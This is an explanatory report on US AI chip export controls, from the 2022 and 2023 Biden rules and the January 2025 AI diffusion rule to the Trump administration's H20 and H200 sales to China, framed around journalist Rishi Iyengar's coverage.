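# Rishi Iyengar's Reporting on the AI Diffusion Rule and Trump Administration Chip Policy

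## Who is Rishi Iyengar, and what are the chip controls he reports on?

Rishi Iyengar is a journalist at *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine about international affairs, where he covers technology and geopolitics, including US policy on AI chips. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most capable ones to China. The Biden administration introduced that requirement, tightened it in October 2023, and in January 2025 published the AI diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for the whole world. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule and later allowed Nvidia to sell some of its chips to China.

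### Iyengar's career and beat

Iyengar grew up in Pune, India, where he studied political science at Fergusson College, then earned a master's in journalism at Columbia University. A copy of his *Foreign Policy* author page, *Rishi Iyengar*, lists two years at *Time* in Hong Kong and six at CNN Business. At *Time* he covered general foreign news. Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists, mentions stories on the Afghan cricket team and the drug war in the Philippines, and Fortune's *Rishi Iyengar* page carries a September 2016 piece on the Philippine president's call for US troops to leave. At CNN he was India editor in New Delhi, then joined the technology team in San Francisco in 2019.

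He then moved to *Foreign Policy*'s Washington office to cover what Talking Biz News described as the intersection of cybersecurity, technology and geopolitics. Iyengar mentioned on Bluesky in March 2025 that he had been living in Washington for two years, so he probably arrived within months of the first large package of chip controls.

His current title is a little unclear. Concordia's *Rishi Iyengar*, a profile on a conference organiser's website, lists him as "Senior Correspondent" at the top but "staff writer" in the biography, which may predate a promotion. His Bluesky profile still listed him as "Staff Writer" in November 2025. He has also co-written *Situation Report*, the magazine's national security newsletter, since April 2025.

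Iyengar reports on policy rather than advocating for it. Many of his 2025 posts relay what officials and executives said at events he attended, including remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on trade with India and by White House adviser Peter Navarro on tariffs. At Nvidia's conference in Washington in October 2025, he noted that chief executive Jensen Huang closed a two-hour speech by thanking the audience for "Making America Great Again".

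The author page gives only an outline of Iyengar's work on chips and AI before 2025. It shows the photographs that ran with fifteen of his articles, up to about the middle of 2024. One is of a plant belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Two others show a panel on AI security at the US Capitol and people probing AI systems for weaknesses at the DEF CON hacking conference. Most of the other twelve concern Ukraine, India, China and the US election, which suggests he is more a foreign affairs reporter with a technology specialism than a full-time chip correspondent. The photographs don't show what the articles argued, and none of Iyengar's articles was available to read. The following account of chip policy therefore draws on other reporting and analysis, and attributes no views on the policy to him.

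### AI chips and compute

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Modern AI models need the same kind of computation. They consist largely of learned numbers, called weights, and both training a model (adjusting the weights) and running it (using them to produce an answer) require enormous amounts of multiplication and addition. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the controls exist because GPUs matter to deep learning, the family of methods behind the current AI boom.

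A chip's usefulness for AI depends on how fast it can move data as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. When a chatbot writes a reply, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each small piece of text, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting. US rules have limited some of these properties but not others, and Nvidia has designed its products for China to take advantage of what the rules leave unrestricted.

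Compute is the total processing capacity available to a developer. Governments targeted it because it depends on physical chips made in very few factories, whereas a training method can be emailed abroad. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the reasoning behind them: the most advanced AI required thousands of top-end processors and memory chips, and China depended on a supply chain for them that ran through the United States and a few allied countries. CSIS credits the administration with foresight because it acted shortly before ChatGPT made the importance of AI obvious to everyone else.

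### What BIS does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls. It writes the export regulations, decides licence applications, and enforces the rules against companies that ship without a licence. Before 2022, few people outside the trade had heard of it. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, which introduces the official who ran the bureau under Biden, says the controls on China made BIS the gatekeeper of America's most prized technology and one of Nvidia's chief regulators.

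An export control is a licence requirement, not quite a ban. BIS decides which goods need a licence for which destinations, and separately decides how to judge applications. It will almost always reject an application under a "presumption of denial", but may well approve one under case-by-case review. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the technical definition of a controlled chip. Federal law prohibits BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing an export licence, according to the Congressional Research Service.

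### The controls of October 2022

The U.S. government first restricted AI chips through private instructions to companies. On September 1, 2022, news broke that it had ordered Nvidia and its American rival AMD to stop sending their best AI chips to China. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD had to halt shipments of its MI250 but could keep selling the older MI100, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Nvidia, which had more to lose, sought exemptions but said it had received no assurance of getting any. Its shares fell 6.5% in after-hours trading, compared with 3.7% for AMD. The order put at risk about $400 million in quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected from China, according to Fortune (2023).

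The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden's staff had spent two years planning the seemingly abrupt controls, and that the president had signed off on the plan by early 2022. Officials believed that America's lead in AI was at stake and that national security depended on it. They also knew that they would have to press allies to adopt matching restrictions, mainly in talks with Japan and the Netherlands, and that the controls might hurt some of America's most valuable companies. Nvidia was then preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet.

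BIS published the full package on October 7, 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the new rule replaced the private orders with a general performance threshold, so any chip above it, whoever made it, needed a licence for export to China. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, describes these licences as "hard-to-get".

Blocking sales of finished chips would achieve little for long if Chinese factories could make equivalents, so the package also covered the means of production. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* lists the cut-offs. BIS would presume denial for equipment that supports the making of:

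- logic chips, which do the computing, at 14 or 16 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or better
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

A smaller figure in nanometres, or a larger number of layers, means a more advanced manufacturing process. The rule also required US citizens and companies to get a licence to support certain advanced chip production in China, so it covered engineers as well as machines. At the same time, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose use of American goods it has not been able to confirm. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the manufacturing controls the most important part and thought the aim was to fatally undermine China's ability to make advanced semiconductors. *United States Announces Export Controls to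 Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, an article in a journal of international law, quotes the government's milder statement of purpose, "to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai never leaves an American port. BIS covered such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so the rule, Lawfare points out, brought every such GPU in the world under US control. No other country restricted GPUs at the time, so without the rule a buyer could have ordered from a foreign factory.

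### A chip for every threshold

A weakness of the October 2022 rule was that it required a licence only for chips that had both high processing power and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its two flagship processors, the A100 and the H100, to below that limit and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Little else that mattered for AI changed. A Chinese developer training a model across thousands of H800s would lose some time to slower communication, but each chip could still do nearly as much AI arithmetic as the version sold in America.

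This was legal and fairly predictable, since the rule contained a published number and a company could keep a large market by altering one specification. Whether the A800 and H800 defeated the rule's purpose depends on how much the slower links held Chinese developers back. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department updated and broadened the controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment, as Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions*. The update, which Henshall (2023) also covered for *Time* in *What to Know about the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports*, extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800.

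The new rule dropped the test of link speed and relied on arithmetic. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 1,600. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts them on a common scale and prevents makers from choosing whichever figure suits them. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a company could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and sold them together.

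According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new threshold in a way that enabled AI work in China, she would control that chip too.

Nvidia did design another chip, the H20, with processing power below the October 2023 limits. This time it had to cut processing power a lot, because that was what the new rule measured. But neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of fast memory. The chip was a poor substitute for an H100 for training a large new model, but rather good for running an existing one. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says the H20's memory bandwidth makes it useful for deploying AI on a large scale, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal with China* calls it "formidable"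 for the same job. Both opposed selling the chip to China, so they had reason to play up its strengths, but the design supports them on this point because generating text depends heavily on memory, which Nvidia had not cut.

AMD did the same with the MI308. Fortune (2025) describes both it and the H20 as processors tailored to the Chinese market and the earlier export controls. The H20 was already on sale in China when the Trump administration took office in 2025 and had to decide whether to allow the sales to continue.

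### Export revenue, allied access and denial

The arguments over chip policy since then turn on three aims, and a gain for one is often a loss for another.

Export revenue is the money US firms earn by selling AI chips, or the use of them, to customers abroad. Nvidia's chip sales are the largest part, but Just Security, an online journal of security law, says American cloud companies also press for wide exports because they rent out computing power around the world. It helps to consider sales to China separately from sales to other countries, because a policy can raise one and lower the other.

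Allied access means that friendly countries, and the companies in them, can buy as many AI chips as they want without conditions they find intolerable. Just Security describes Washington's own interest in allied access as promoting American systems and standards of governance worldwide. Access is different from allied compliance, which Biden's officials sought in their talks with Japan and the Netherlands and which concerns what an ally agrees to withhold from China.

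Denial means keeping from China the chips and chipmaking tools that would add to its military power and its ability to develop AI. The two are hard to separate, because the same chip can train a model for an online shop or for an army. The stronger version of the aim is to stop China from reaching the front rank in AI at all, while the weaker version, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) states it, is to slow Chinese AI down and give the United States more time to advance its own. A sale that defeats the stronger aim may do only modest harm to the weaker one, and the government has never clearly said which it is pursuing. As late as February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) listed the controls' desired end state and how to measure their success among the questions US policy had yet to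 resolve.

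## What did the AI diffusion rule require, and why was it withdrawn?

Before 2025, US chip controls applied to China and some forty other countries that Washington distrusted or thought likely to pass chips on. A company in Poland or India could buy any number of Nvidia processors without a licence. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS published on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In CSIS's podcast on the rule, *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen called it the Biden administration's biggest move on AI and geopolitics since the original controls of October 2022. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13.

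### Three groups of countries

*The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the most advanced chips would need a licence for every destination, and that BIS would use country allocations of computing power, measured in TPP, to decide who could receive them. On paper, even a British university needed a licence, but the rule made exceptions, and some buyers could get out of the requirement more easily than others.

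The rule almost completely exempted companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. A licence exception let companies based in those 18 partners import chips in any quantity, subject to some paperwork. Eligibility depended on where the parent company was based as well as where the chips were delivered, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm could not use the exception.

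Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, were at the other end. There were 22 of them, according to International Intrigue's *The new rules that could upend AI*. The rule changed little for them because, as ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* notes, export controls and sanctions already barred them from acquiring advanced GPUs.

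Every other country fell into a middle group, where the limits applied. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) puts the group at about 150 countries, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) puts it at 120.

### How many chips a middle-group country could buy

For the years 2025 to 2027, BIS planned to license exports of up to 790 million TPP in total to each country in the middle group. To turn that into chips, take Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit comes to

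790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000 chips over three years. Because the limit counted computing power, a country that bought faster processors would get fewer of them. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, and the same allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of those.

Fifty thousand H100s would be plenty for a country's universities but too few for a country that wanted its own leading AI company. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster in Memphis by the end of 2024. But the rule offered several better ways to get chips, and the limit applied only to buyers who could not use any of them.

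| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the barred group | About 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Country allocation | Buyers with an individual licence | About 50,000 per country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Agreement between governments | Countries that matched US export and security standards | About 100,000 per country |
| National approval | Trusted data-centre operators based in the middle group | About 320,000 over two years |
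| Universal approval | Trusted operators based in the US or the 18 partners | 7% of the operator's worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country |

Small orders and chips installed by approved operators did not count against a country's allocation. BIS would vet an operator's security and ties to China once, then let it import chips without a new licence for each shipment. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that AI data centres would have had to meet tougher security standards to import chips.

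Universal approval strongly favoured the big American cloud companies. One that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have used the 7% allowance to install 70,000 in India, more than all of India's unapproved buyers together could import under the country's allocation in three years. It could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top group in total, and an American operator had to keep at least half in the United States. Indian customers might therefore have had access to a good deal of compute, but they would have rented much of it from American companies on American terms.

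### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. Limits on chips do little good if a rival can copy a finished model, which fits on a few hard drives. The control covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq, BIS was aiming at the next generation of American and foreign models, and offered an exception to companies based in low-risk countries if they took specific security measures.

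The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. This was hard to avoid, since requiring a licence for something already on the internet achieves nothing, but CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified an awkward side effect. If a developer in a middle-group country trained an advanced model on US-controlled hardware, the weights would fall under US export controls unless the developer published them. That would give the developer a reason to work with open models, and China was presenting itself as the patron of open development through DeepSeek and other projects.

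### The case for the rule

The Biden administration's most concrete argument for the rule was that it would stop Chinese companies from getting access to chips through third countries. A Chinese company that could not order an H100 from Nvidia might buy one from a middleman in Southeast Asia, or rent time on one in a foreign data centre without importing it. National security adviser Jake Sullivan, quoted in Dawn, said the rule would make it hard for competitors to evade the controls through smuggling or remote access.

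The rule probably would have helped limit both chip rental and smuggling. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* judged that the approval system would stop Chinese firms from renting chips at approved data centres. Those firms could still have gone through other companies in middle-group countries, using the small-order exemption or the country allocation, though for much smaller quantities. The small-order exemption looks weaker than the country allocation because a determined smuggler could set up more buyers with little extra effort. Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, backed the rule but wanted BIS to lower the exemption's threshold.

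Sullivan's second purpose was to influence where data centres were built. In Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules* (2025), a copy of a New York Times report, he says the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States or in close allies, so that it "does not get offshored like chips and batteries". This aim is separate from denying chips to China, and it explains some features of the rule that concern about smuggling doesn't. For example, the rule required American operators to keep half their computing power at home, although no Chinese company would gain from Microsoft building a secure data centre in Switzerland.

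The rule was also meant to give Washington bargaining power. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes it as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the AI market. Governments had to sign an agreement with Washington to have their limits doubled, and companies had to accept American security standards to get approval. In 2024 the Biden administration had already let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the United Arab Emirates on condition, among other things, that the Emirati firm G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. The Center for European Policy Analysis says that deal inspired the diffusion rule.

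All of this assumes that chip controls hurt Chinese AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, submitted evidence that they do in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*. Leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba have acknowledged the effects, and Chinese companies have less compute than American ones and pay more for it. This is decent evidence for stopping chips from leaking to China, but it is much less useful for judging whether a limit on exports to Poland would stop any leaks.

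### Objections from industry and think tanks

Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, wrote in a blog post that the restrictions reached "mainstream computing applications" and would do nothing for US security. *Outgoing US government upsets everyone*, an article on a telecoms news site, reproduces much of the post. It also quotes John Neuffer, who led the chipmakers' trade association, objecting that the administration had rushed out a major change days before leaving office, without meaningful input from industry. He predicted that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors. Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, had attacked a draft a week earlier. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck accused BIS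 of extreme regulatory overreach and expected Chinese cloud companies to win the business.

The objection about lost sales was weaker in the short run than it sounds. In early 2025 Nvidia was selling its best chips about as fast as TSMC could make them, so a processor that couldn't go to Malaysia would most likely have gone to a buyer in Texas. Nvidia would have lost sales if supply had caught up with demand, and the limit ran to the end of 2027, which left time for that to happen.

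Brookings argued that, in the longer term, the limits would lower world demand for US-designed chips and encourage countries to build computing systems that didn't depend on American suppliers. ITIF similarly argued that a country that has to choose between the United States and China may not choose the United States. CSIS warned of a slow drift away from US control, rather than a break, as middle-group countries reduced their reliance on Washington much as Western governments had been reducing theirs on Beijing.

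Defenders of the rule could reply that countries had few Chinese chips to turn to. China's main AI chip designer, Huawei, could not make enough chips for the Chinese market. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. A country that had reached its cap of 50,000 H100s could not have bought equivalent chips from Huawei in any quantity. I don't think that settles the matter, because a government planning a national AI industry considers who will be a reliable supplier in ten years, and the rule gave about 150 governments a reason to see the United States as less reliable.

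The hardest objection to answer is ITIF's complaint that the rule was poorly targeted, though ITIF granted that chips were reaching US competitors through third countries and that the problem was "quite real". A handful of trading hubs matter for smuggling, but the rule restricted well over a hundred countries. Even the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies conceded in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule's rigidity would have hampered allies and partners. The defence of the rule's breadth is that if BIS restricts Malaysia alone, the middlemen open an office somewhere else. A worldwide system avoids that problem, but only if BIS can run it, and CEPA describes the agency as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped.

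### Why India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland minded

Few middle-group countries were close to their chip limits. In the same month as the rule, India's government announced a national pool of roughly 18,700 GPUs, well inside the limit, although the conglomerate Reliance reportedly had plans for data centres that could have gone far beyond it. The immediate effect of the grouping was to rank America's partners publicly. FDD describes the limits as depending on a country's willingness to prevent diversion to China, so being placed in the middle group looked like a judgment about whether a country could be trusted.

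Some countries' exclusion from the favoured group of 18 was hard to defend. From the New World, a newsletter that argued for repeal, singled out Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, and CEPA mentions Estonia and Poland, both democracies and NATO members. Nvidia employs thousands of engineers in Israel, where they design much of its networking equipment, yet Israeli buyers faced a limit on the finished product. Switzerland was excluded, while Ireland, which is also neutral, was in the group.

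The rule was an insult to the European Union and also created a legal problem. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but a company sending H100s from Berlin to Warsaw would have had to satisfy American licensing rules. The European Commission objected on the day the rule was published.

India's complaint was more about strategy. The US had spent years courting India as a counterweight to China, but the rule gave 18 other partners better access to the technology both governments cared about most. ORF America, the US affiliate of an Indian think tank, criticizes the lack of consultation and says the rule could have pushed partners towards Chinese AI.

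### The withdrawal of May 13, 2025

The Biden administration left its successor to decide whether the rule would take effect. One analyst quoted by Fortune said the administration was "rolling the dice" that Trump's team would agree with its approach to China. There was some reason to expect agreement, since Trump's first administration had restricted Huawei.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that by early May, officials wanted a simpler framework. It added that any replacement would face the same three competing priorities: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with other countries. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not enforce it in the meantime.

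The official reasons for withdrawing the rule closely matched critics' complaints. The department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation, according to PBS's Associated Press report, *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The announcement coincided with Trump's tour of the Gulf, where governments wanted chips in quantities that would have been hard to get under the rule.

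In *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, Crouse (2025) names India, Switzerland and Mexico among the countries freed from the limits. But the department offered no replacement system, and this was FDD's main criticism. The law firm O'Melveny expected the United States to negotiate with each country individually. That would keep the leverage Biden's officials had wanted but drop the published tiers, so a country's access would depend more on what it could offer Washington. In June, Iyengar's magazine, *Foreign Policy*, published a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) that urged the administration to promote American applications, cloud services and data centres abroad as well as chips.

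### The guidance on Huawei chips

BIS issued new guidance on the same day, and parts of it were stricter than anything in the diffusion rule. It warned companies that they could break US law by using certain advanced Chinese chips, including three Huawei Ascend models, anywhere in the world.

O'Melveny explains that BIS considered such chips likely to be products of American technology or equipment, and so subject to US export rules wherever they were. Making or transferring them would then have required a licence, which BIS presumed nobody had obtained. A separate provision forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. Together, these rules could make a Malaysian company liable for using a Huawei processor it had bought legally under Malaysian law.

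BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere violated US export controls. After publication, the bureau softened this to a warning about the risks, but China's commerce ministry still protested. By making the chips legally risky to own, the guidance addressed the fear that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. It is unlikely to have reassured countries that already resented American control over their chip purchases.

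BIS also issued guidance on diversion, which listed warning signs that a customer might be passing American chips on, set out checks that exporters should make, and cautioned companies about letting Chinese firms use American chips to train AI models. BIS was pursuing some of the diffusion rule's aims by asking sellers to be more suspicious of customers, without limiting how many chips a country could buy.

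### A rule on the books for eighteen months

In an update to its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had only begun the rescission and had promised to complete it with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Because an announcement does not repeal a federal regulation, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until then, although BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it.

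The notice came eighteen months later. On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the diffusion rule in a regulation that also imposed new controls on remote access and on chip exports to several third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept both an exception for companies that handle advanced chips during manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

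The long gap created uncertainty for exporters. Parts of the diffusion rule had merely written earlier BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after May 2025 whether those parts still applied. Exporters could be fairly confident that BIS would not punish them for ignoring the country limits, but they could be less sure which of the older obligations still applied.

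## Why did the Trump administration let Nvidia sell chips to China?

Trump administration officials argued that selling Nvidia's chips to China would keep Chinese developers on American technology and take customers from Huawei, but they were also bargaining with Beijing over trade. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit within Biden's limits, and in July it let them resume. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Beijing then restricted imports of the chips, so Chinese companies received far fewer than Washington had licensed.

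### The H20 ban and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship H20 chips to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Few buyers elsewhere wanted a chip designed to meet U.S. export limits on China, and Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia reused some of the materials.

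The ban lasted three months. FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia announced on July 15 that it would resume sales, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. AMD received similar assurances about its MI308.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations. The first was that the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reported. Lutnick added that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The second was that the sales were part of a trade deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, also saw the decision as a bargain, noting that Beijing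 had shown goodwill on rare earths and approved an acquisition by the American software company Synopsys.

These explanations don't fit together very well. If selling H20s was good for the United States, Washington didn't need magnets in return, whereas calling the sales a concession implies that officials saw some drawback to them. The trade explanation accounts better for the timing, since the argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent applied just as well in April.

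### Why a weak training chip could run models well

Nvidia's published specifications put numbers on the H20's trade-off between arithmetic and memory:

| Chip | Processing power (TPP) | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 |

A developer training a model would need between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, plus the electricity and networking to run them. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes. When generating text for a single user, an H20 can read all the weights about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70), compared with about 48 times for an H100.

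The H20's advantage shrinks in a busy data centre, where a chip can serve many users with each reading of the weights and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. But the division between training and use was also becoming less clear by 2025. Developers were training reasoning models by having them write many attempted answers and reinforcing the good ones, and the H20 does that kind of writing well. The Fulcrum correctly describes the H20 as suited to running models but short of what leading developers need for training, though this slightly understates its value. Unlike the H20, the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic, and it has faster memory than both.

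### A 15% share, and few sales to take it from

On August 11, 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for export licences. Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that Trump claimed to have negotiated the deal personally with Huang and did not rule out a similar deal for a less advanced version of Nvidia's best chips.

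The arrangement had legal problems. A statute bars charging for export licences, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also points to the Constitution's prohibition on export taxes. Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to challenge the payment in court, but they had agreed to it. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation to implement the 15%.

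Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on July 31 to answer questions about alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Approves China Chip Sales*, such restrictions push Chinese companies to develop their own advanced chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, and 15% of that would have been $7.5 million.

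### The H200 and the 25% tariff

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take a 25% cut. This was hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reassurance in July, because the H200 was from Nvidia's second-best generation of chips. Trump had also considered allowing a chip from the newer Blackwell line, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* notes that on the morning of December 8, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had disrupted an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s to China.

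CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes how the government put the decision into effect in two steps. On January 13, 2026, BIS began permitting sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. The next day, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would import the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and then ship them to China. The payment works like an export fee, but it is legally an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

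Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that BIS would review applications case by case, subject to security requirements. The rule also capped exports of any chip to China at half of what the company had sold in the United States. The forum post cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s to American customers, in which case it could have exported about a million to China.

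### How many chips reached China

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the number of H200s must be somewhat lower.

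BIS was not the main obstacle to H200 exports. Its head, Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026, he told Congress that "very few" of the chips had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

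Beijing loosened its block in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, fewer than the committee's figure for Tencent.

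The best evidence on deliveries is AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

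Those numbers are hard to reconcile. Press reports early in the year put the H200's price in China at around $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, while a stock of 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. If Kessler was right in July, Nvidia can't have sold many of them in earlier quarters, so either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales. Tens of thousands of chips probably reached companies on the mainland, a small fraction of what BIS had approved.

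### The case for selling

The argument about dependence is mainly about software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA tools, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer outside programmers improving its own tools, and Washington can still threaten to cut off access to Nvidia's technology.

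Sales would also take money from Huawei. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that they would move money from Chinese competitors to American companies and fund research into the next generation of chips. Huang made a similar case to Congress in December 2026, after resigning from Nvidia. According to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026), he warned that restrictions could let Huawei grow in a protected home market before expanding abroad, and compared this with the contest over 5G networks.

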